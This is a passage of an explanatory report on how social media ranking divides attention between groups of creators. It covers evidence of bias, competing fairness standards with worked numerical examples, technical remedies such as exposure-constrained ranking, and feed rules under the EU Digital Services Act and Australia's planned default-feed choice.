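Moderation software could lower Black creators' exposure without such a rule. Harris and colleagues cite research in which automated systems were more likely to classify Black users' speech as offensive. They also describe a case in which TikTok flagged the phrase "Black Lives Matter" in a creator's profile as inappropriate but did not flag "white supremacy". If a platform wrongly removes or restricts more posts by Black creators, those creators lose exposure before ranking begins.

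Some creators report reaching people mainly when they talk about their identity. Brandeis Marshall, a data ethics consultant who is Black, told Davis that her posts about race do better on LinkedIn than her other posts. Harris and colleagues cite a study of disabled YouTube creators who struggled to reach people without a particular interest in their disability. This pattern could arise because an engagement-based feed learns to show a group's posts mainly when they cover one topic, or because audiences prefer those posts.

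The data on income is better. *Black-White Pay Gap in Influencer Marketing* (2025) analysed 3,683 Instagram advertising campaigns between 2018 and 2021, with 7,987 influencers, 18% of whom were Black. Black influencers earned an average of $84 per post and white influencers $73. After adjusting for followers, past engagement, brand and several other factors, the study found a difference of only about 0.5%, which could easily be due to chance.

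Black influencers' monthly income was less stable, however, typically swinging about 12% more than that of white influencers (a 26% higher variance). The study links this to Black influencers with at least 50,000 followers. They earned 18.5% more per post than comparable white influencers when public attention to racial inequality was high, such as during Black History Month or after the murder of George Floyd, and 7.6% less at other times. Smaller influencers showed no such pattern.

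This study can't substitute for a study of exposure. It compares people with similar follower counts and past engagement, so if a platform had made it harder for Black creators to gain followers, this comparison would hide that disadvantage. It also includes only people who had already found paid work through one agency.

Neither the interviews nor the pay study measured how often a platform showed posts by Black creators. One obstacle is the lack of data on race. According to Behzad and colleagues, only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have reported theirs. The agency in the pay study, however, recorded both race and impressions. With such data, researchers could compare how often Instagram showed posts by Black and white influencers who had similar numbers of followers and took part in the same campaign. If they found a gap, they would still need to compare the ranked feed with another,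 such as a chronological one, to tell whether ranking had caused it.

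## What a fair division of attention would be and how feeds could be changed

Even a study that proved ranking had caused a gap would not show that the gap was unfair. That takes a standard for how a platform should divide attention, and three candidates come up again and again:

- Exposure in proportion to group size. A group with 40% of the authors gets 40% of the exposure.
- Exposure in proportion to merit. A group whose posts hold a third of the total value to readers gets a third of the exposure.
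- Equal treatment of similar posts. Two posts that are alike in every way that should count get the same exposure on average, whoever wrote them.

Merit here means usefulness to readers, for example the chance that a viewer is glad to have seen the post. The second standard can also apply to single posts. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, gives a version in which a better post may not get more exposure per unit of merit than a worse one:

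if merit(*a*) ≥ merit(*b*), then exposure(*a*) ÷ merit(*a*) ≤ exposure(*b*) ÷ merit(*b*)

This rule only limits how much the better post can gain, so an equal division satisfies it too.

The three standards can conflict. Suppose group A has 60 authors and group B has 40, and each author writes one post. Viewers are glad to see a strong post 60% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. A's authors wrote 40 strong posts and 20 weak ones, which gives a total merit of 40 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3 = 30. B's authors wrote 10 strong posts and 30 weak ones, for a total of 15. B therefore has 40% of the authors and a third of the merit. The table shows five ways to divide 9,000 views.

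| How the feed divides views | Strong post by A | Weak post by A | Strong post by B | Weak post by B | B's share | Standards met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among all posts | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40% | Size, equal treatment |
| By each post's merit | 120 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 33% | Merit, equal treatment |
| By merit within each group, with 40% set aside for B | 108 | 54 | 144 | 72 | 40% | Size |
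| Only strong posts from A, all posts from B | 150 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 33% | Merit, for group totals only |
| Only strong posts from either group | 180 | 0 | 180 | 0 | 20% | Equal treatment |

No feed could meet the first two standards at once here, because B's share of authors differs from its share of merit. The last row most resembles a selective engagement-based feed. It treats identical posts identically, yet B gets half the attention that its share of authors would give it.

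The fourth row would pass an audit of group totals alone, even though a strong post by B gets half as many views as a strong post by A. Ferrara warns about this kind of cancellation, in which a system favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The thesis describes a test that trains a second model to guess people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the guesses are more accurate than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, regardless of the totals. Another test checks whether group membership still predicts rank among people who are the same on every feature relevant to the task.

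### Gaps that reflect what readers choose

One view is that a platform owes authors only equal treatment, so if readers simply like one group's posts more, it should leave the resulting gap in attention alone. Readers' attention is their own, and nobody is entitled to an audience. A person who opens an app for ten minutes can spend them on football, friends or one political party without owing anyone else equal time. If the platform corrects the gap, readers see posts they want less. Someone also has to decide which groups count, which gives them power over public debate. Every author belongs to many groups at once, and a correction for one group can widen the gap for another.

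Singh and Joachims start from a different premise, that a ranking system has responsibilities to the people and things it ranks as well as to its users. This is easier to accept for job applicants, whose income may depend on their rank, than for holiday photos. They also note that the right fairness goal can depend on the application, and their method leaves the choice open.

A more damaging objection is that measured merit partly reflects past exposure. If A's posts had 10,000 views and B's had 2,000, and viewers liked 5% of both, A has 500 likes and B has 100. A platform that treats likes as merit and divides exposure in proportion will give A five times as much, even though viewers liked both at the same rate.

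Dividing likes by views fixes that example but not the next one. Suppose followers like 8% of an author's posts and strangers like 3%, for both groups. Earlier exposure has brought A more followers, so they make up 40% of A's viewers and only 10% of B's. The like rates are then:

- group A: 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 3% = 5.0%
- group B: 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.5%

The posts are equally good, and the difference comes entirely from who had an audience already.

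Someone who defends readers' choices could reasonably reply that followers really do enjoy the posts more, so the 5% is real, and that A may have earned those followers with good posts. To compare the posts themselves, the platform can show both groups' posts to random strangers in random places, where both would score 3%. On this view, the platform should improve its measurement and doesn't need a quota.

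This reply seems right about new posts, but the better measurement itself requires changing the feed, because the platform must give exposure to authors who haven't earned it by the usual score. Random exposure also doesn't give B the followers it would have gained if its earlier posts had been seen as often as A's. A gap that remains under random exposure is much stronger evidence of choice than one calculated from ordinary like counts.

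Random exposure can't remove prejudice, though. If viewers like the same words less under a woman's name, her posts will score lower in any sample of viewers. Whether a reader's feelings about the author should count probably depends on the post. A photo of a birthday cake is worth more from a sister than from a stranger, but a warning about a flooded road is not. Readers also don't always endorse the preferences their clicks suggest, as Agan and colleagues found on Facebook.

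### Randomised ranking under an exposure constraint

The most direct remedy builds a group condition into the ranking. In Singh and Joachims' version, the platform:

1. estimates how useful each post is and how much attention each place in the list gets;
2. chooses a condition, such as equal average exposure for two groups;
3. calculates how often each post should appear in each place, so that expected usefulness is as high as the condition allows;
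4. draws an order at random on each visit, using those probabilities.

Two posts are enough to show how this works. A's post has a usefulness of 0.80 and B's has 0.76. First place gets an attention weight of 1 and second place 0.631, as in the example with six job applicants. If *p* is the probability that A's post goes first, then:

- exposure of A's post = *p* + 0.631(1 − *p*) = 0.631 + 0.369*p*
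- exposure of B's post = (1 − *p*) + 0.631*p* = 1 − 0.369*p*
- expected usefulness = 0.80 × A's exposure + 0.76 × B's exposure = 1.2648 + 0.01476*p*

Without a fairness condition, the platform always puts A's post first, because usefulness rises with *p*. Equal exposure requires 0.631 + 0.369*p* = 1 − 0.369*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. Exposure in proportion to usefulness requires a ratio of 0.80 to 0.76 between the two exposures, which gives *p* = 0.557.

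| Condition | A's post goes first | A's exposure | B's exposure | Expected usefulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.000 | 0.631 | 1.2796 | |
| In proportion to usefulness | 55.7% | 0.836 | 0.795 | 1.2730 | 0.5% |
| Equal | 50% | 0.816 | 0.816 | 1.2722 | 0.6% |

B's exposure rises by more than a quarter, while usefulness to readers falls by about half a percent. In the example with six applicants, the same method would close the women's 45% shortfall and reduce usefulness by about 0.4%.

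These losses are small because the posts are almost equally useful. Each visit that shows B's post first loses 0.369 times the difference in usefulness, so if B's post had a usefulness of only 0.40, equal exposure would reduce total usefulness by 7%. Exposure in proportion to usefulness would then be impossible, because A's post would need twice as much exposure as B's, and always putting it first would give it only about 1.6 times as much.

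The calculation also assumes the model's scores are accurate. If the model scores B's posts too low, readers lose less than calculated and may even gain.

A platform can also get the attention weights wrong. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites research on visual outliers, items that stand out from their neighbours and draw more attention than items in that place usually do. If A's post has a striking picture and gets full attention in either place, alternating the two posts gives A an exposure of 1 and B only 0.82. The paper proposes showing rankings with unknown exposure less often.

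A platform can also build the fairness condition into the model's training instead of reordering its output afterwards. According to *Fairness in Ranking*, this usually reduces accuracy less. Either way, the platform needs to know or guess each person's group, and the figures for small groups are noisy. Ferrara found that standard fairness measures often give false alarms for small subgroups and miss real differences in large ones.

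LinkedIn has used a group condition in its live search for job candidates. In the company's randomised test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no effect on its business measures. However, the later outside audit suggests that a condition in the code doesn't guarantee the result. Meta's system for housing ads is another live example, but neither product ranks ordinary posts. Singh and Joachims tested their method on two ranking problems with existing data, which shows that the arithmetic works but not how people would react to the reordered lists.

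### Balancing exposure over many rankings

A platform can get a similar result without drawing lots by tracking how much attention each author has received. Biega and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name "equity of attention". A single list can't give two equally good posts equal attention, because one has to come first. Over a series of lists, however, the attention each author receives can match the merit of their posts. Researchers call this amortised fairness, after spreading a cost over time.

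Suppose the same two usefulness scores now belong to two authors, A and B, who appear together in list after list. A is due 0.80 ÷ 1.56 = 51.3% of the attention. The platform puts A first in the first list, and after that it puts first whichever author has received less than their due. Over ten lists, the first places go to A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B, A, A. A comes first again in the tenth list because, after nine lists, A has received 7.524 units of attention and was due 7.527.

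The published method protects readers better by limiting how much quality any one list may lose and finding the fairest list within that limit. It also works on individuals, so it needs no group labels. If every author gets attention in proportion to merit, so does every group, as far as the merit scores can be trusted.

The method was designed for listings such as job candidates and rooms to let, which stay on a site for weeks. It suits posts less well because most stop attracting attention within days. A platform would therefore have to balance exposure by author, making up for the views a good post missed by showing a later post to more people, even if that one is less interesting. Timing also matters because a political candidate who gets too few views before an election gains little from extra ones afterwards. Biega and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data and Airbnb listings,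 not on live users.

### Reserving exposure for new authors

With exploration, the platform sets aside some exposure for authors the model has little data on. It shows their posts to a limited number of people, records the response per view, and uses the result in later ranking.

Suppose a platform has a million views a day, and viewers like 6% of the posts they see. It reserves 5% of the views, or 50,000, and gives 100 each to 500 new authors. Twenty-five of these authors are very good, and viewers like 10% of their posts. For the other 475, the rate is 3.7%. The reserved views produce about 2,000 likes instead of 3,000, which lowers the platform's total by 1.7%. If the platform promotes everyone with at least eight likes, it will find about 20 of the 25 very good authors and will also promote about 15 of the others by chance.

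The effect of this on a group depends on its share of new authors. If a minority has 15% of ordinary exposure and 30% of new authors, its total share of exposure rises from 15% to only 15.75% (0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 30). Any larger benefit would have to come later, from followers the promoted authors gain. But if most test viewers belong to the majority and everyone prefers their own group, as in the earlier test-audience example, exploration will pick up the existing gap and reproduce it.

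X's push for little-seen posts is an example of exploration on a live platform. The published code includes the rule but no figures on how it affects small authors. If X has raised the follower limit as far as Mick reports, the smallest accounts now compete for the same push with accounts that have many times as many followers.

### Changing account suggestions

The remedies described so far change who gets seen today. Changing which accounts a platform suggests affects who follows whom, and therefore every later feed, including chronological ones.

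The simplest change is to suggest minority accounts more often. In the earlier example, a minority with 30% of the accounts got only 26% of new follows, because people refused half of the accounts from outside their own group. If everyone gets the same mix of suggestions, minority accounts need to make up 34.5% of them to get 30% of new follows. People would then refuse 22% of suggestions, slightly more than the 19% they refuse when minority accounts make up 22% of suggestions.

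A platform could also choose a method that doesn't favour popular accounts. Node2Vec was the only such method among the five that Ferrara and colleagues simulated, and it barely changed the minority's visibility. A remedy for inequality between people can therefore leave a gap between groups in place. Their simulation can't show whether switching methods would make suggestions less relevant to users, because they assumed that all five methods' suggestions were equally relevant. They also mention modified versions of PageRank that divide importance more fairly between groups.

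There is less evidence from live platforms. Twitter probably adjusted its suggestions to promote variety, but nobody has published how that affected any group.

### Chronological and non-profiled feeds

Politicians have mostly taken up a blunter remedy, letting users turn off personalised ranking. A chronological feed removes the model's predictions and any bias in them. But it doesn't meet any of the three standards unless authors happen to have the same number of followers and post equally often. It favours people who post a lot, people who post just before their followers look, and groups that gained followers while ranking was on, so its effect on a group depends on that group's starting position.

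A non-profiled feed ranks posts without using data about the viewer's behaviour or interests, but it can still recommend posts from strangers. When TikTok introduced such a feed in Europe in 2023, it said the feed would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. TikTok offered chronological feeds of followed accounts and friends separately.

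For a minority, a list of popular posts may be worse than a personalised feed. In the earlier test-audience example, majority posts have an average like rate of 9% and minority posts 6%, so majority posts fill the list. Majority readers lose nothing, since they still like 10% of what they see. Minority readers like only 5%, when they could like 10% with a personalised feed, and minority authors hardly appear.

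Meta and other platforms have repeatedly objected that users claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less when they get them, Hutchinson reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026). Hutchinson asks whether lower engagement is bad for anyone except the companies. Less time in an app is a poor measure of what users lose, and when Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users which posts they wanted, the answers did not clearly favour either feed.

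Letting users switch to a chronological feed has little effect if few of them do. If a group gets 24% of exposure in the ranked feed and 20% in the chronological one, and a tenth of users switch, the group's share of all exposure falls by 0.4 percentage points. The drop could be even smaller, since users who switch are likely to spend less time scrolling.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to very large ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Several of its articles concern ranking:

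- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use, and any options users have to change them.
- Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create at least once a year. These include risks to elections and public debate, and to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.
- Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, and lists changes to recommender systems among the possible measures.
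- Article 38 requires at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. It doesn't require that option to be chronological.
- Article 40 gives approved researchers access to platforms' data for studying these risks.

Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission, which enforces the rules for very large platforms, has used them to investigate ranking systems. In December 2024, after Romania annulled the first round of a presidential election, it opened a case on whether TikTok had properly handled risks to elections, including those from its recommender system. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender system and the switch to one based on Grok, the AI model of Musk's company xAI. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches. It found, among other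 things, that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, which matters for measuring attention gaps.

Analysts say that platforms made the non-profiled option hard to find (Pearlman, 2026, *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*). In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom against Meta and ordered the company to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a non-profiled feed once they had chosen it, instead of switching them back.

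The Act sets no standard for how platforms should divide exposure between groups. A gap could still count as a risk to non-discrimination or public debate under Article 34, and the platform would then have to assess it and respond. But the platform makes the first assessment, and the law doesn't specify which groups to compare or which baseline to use. Of the measures listed above, Article 40 may help most with studying gaps between groups, because outside researchers have rarely had exposure data. Article 38 lets readers choose an alternative feed, which helps an under-exposed group only if that feed favours it and enough people switch.

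### Australia's choice of default feed

According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), the government's planned reform requires platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. One option includes personalised recommendations, and the other shows the friends and creators a user follows. This plan is narrower than the move to chronological defaults that some coverage described.

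Most experts Pearlman consulted would have preferred ranked feeds to be off by default. Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that the communications minister, Anika Wells, ruled that out. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, told Pearlman that inertia might keep many people from opting out. A prompt that everyone has to answer should do better than a hidden setting. The choice is also supposed to last, so a platform that offers a Following tab but returns users to recommendations on every visit wouldn't comply with the plan.

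The legal basis is a power to make rules for feeds, which are not yet finished. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) let the minister require "user empowerment tools", which include control over the kind of content a service recommends. In October the minister reduced her own powers under the bill, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026). Parliament passed the bill on 25 November. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care and is consulting on the rules for feeds. Those rules will determine which services must offer the choice and how the controls work. The maximum penalty for breaching the duty is A$109.2 million or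 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the US government objected during the consultation to possible mandates "such as forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". The announced plan contains neither mandate. Australia's opposition was concerned that large penalties could push platforms to restrict lawful speech.

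The plan doesn't address gaps between groups, and the wider duty of care probably doesn't either. In a commentary on the September draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) found little to suggest that the duty would cover risks to democracy, elections or fundamental rights, which are central to the EU's law. The draft defines safety in terms of harmful content and conduct, which doesn't include a group getting too little exposure.

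The feed choice could still change who gets seen, depending on how services order posts, which the government has left open. Users who choose followed accounts decide which authors can appear, but GeekRadar notes that the service still decides the order of their posts. In the simulation by Morini and colleagues, a feed that favoured followed accounts divided exposure between creators much less equally when it sorted posts by popularity than when it put the newest first.
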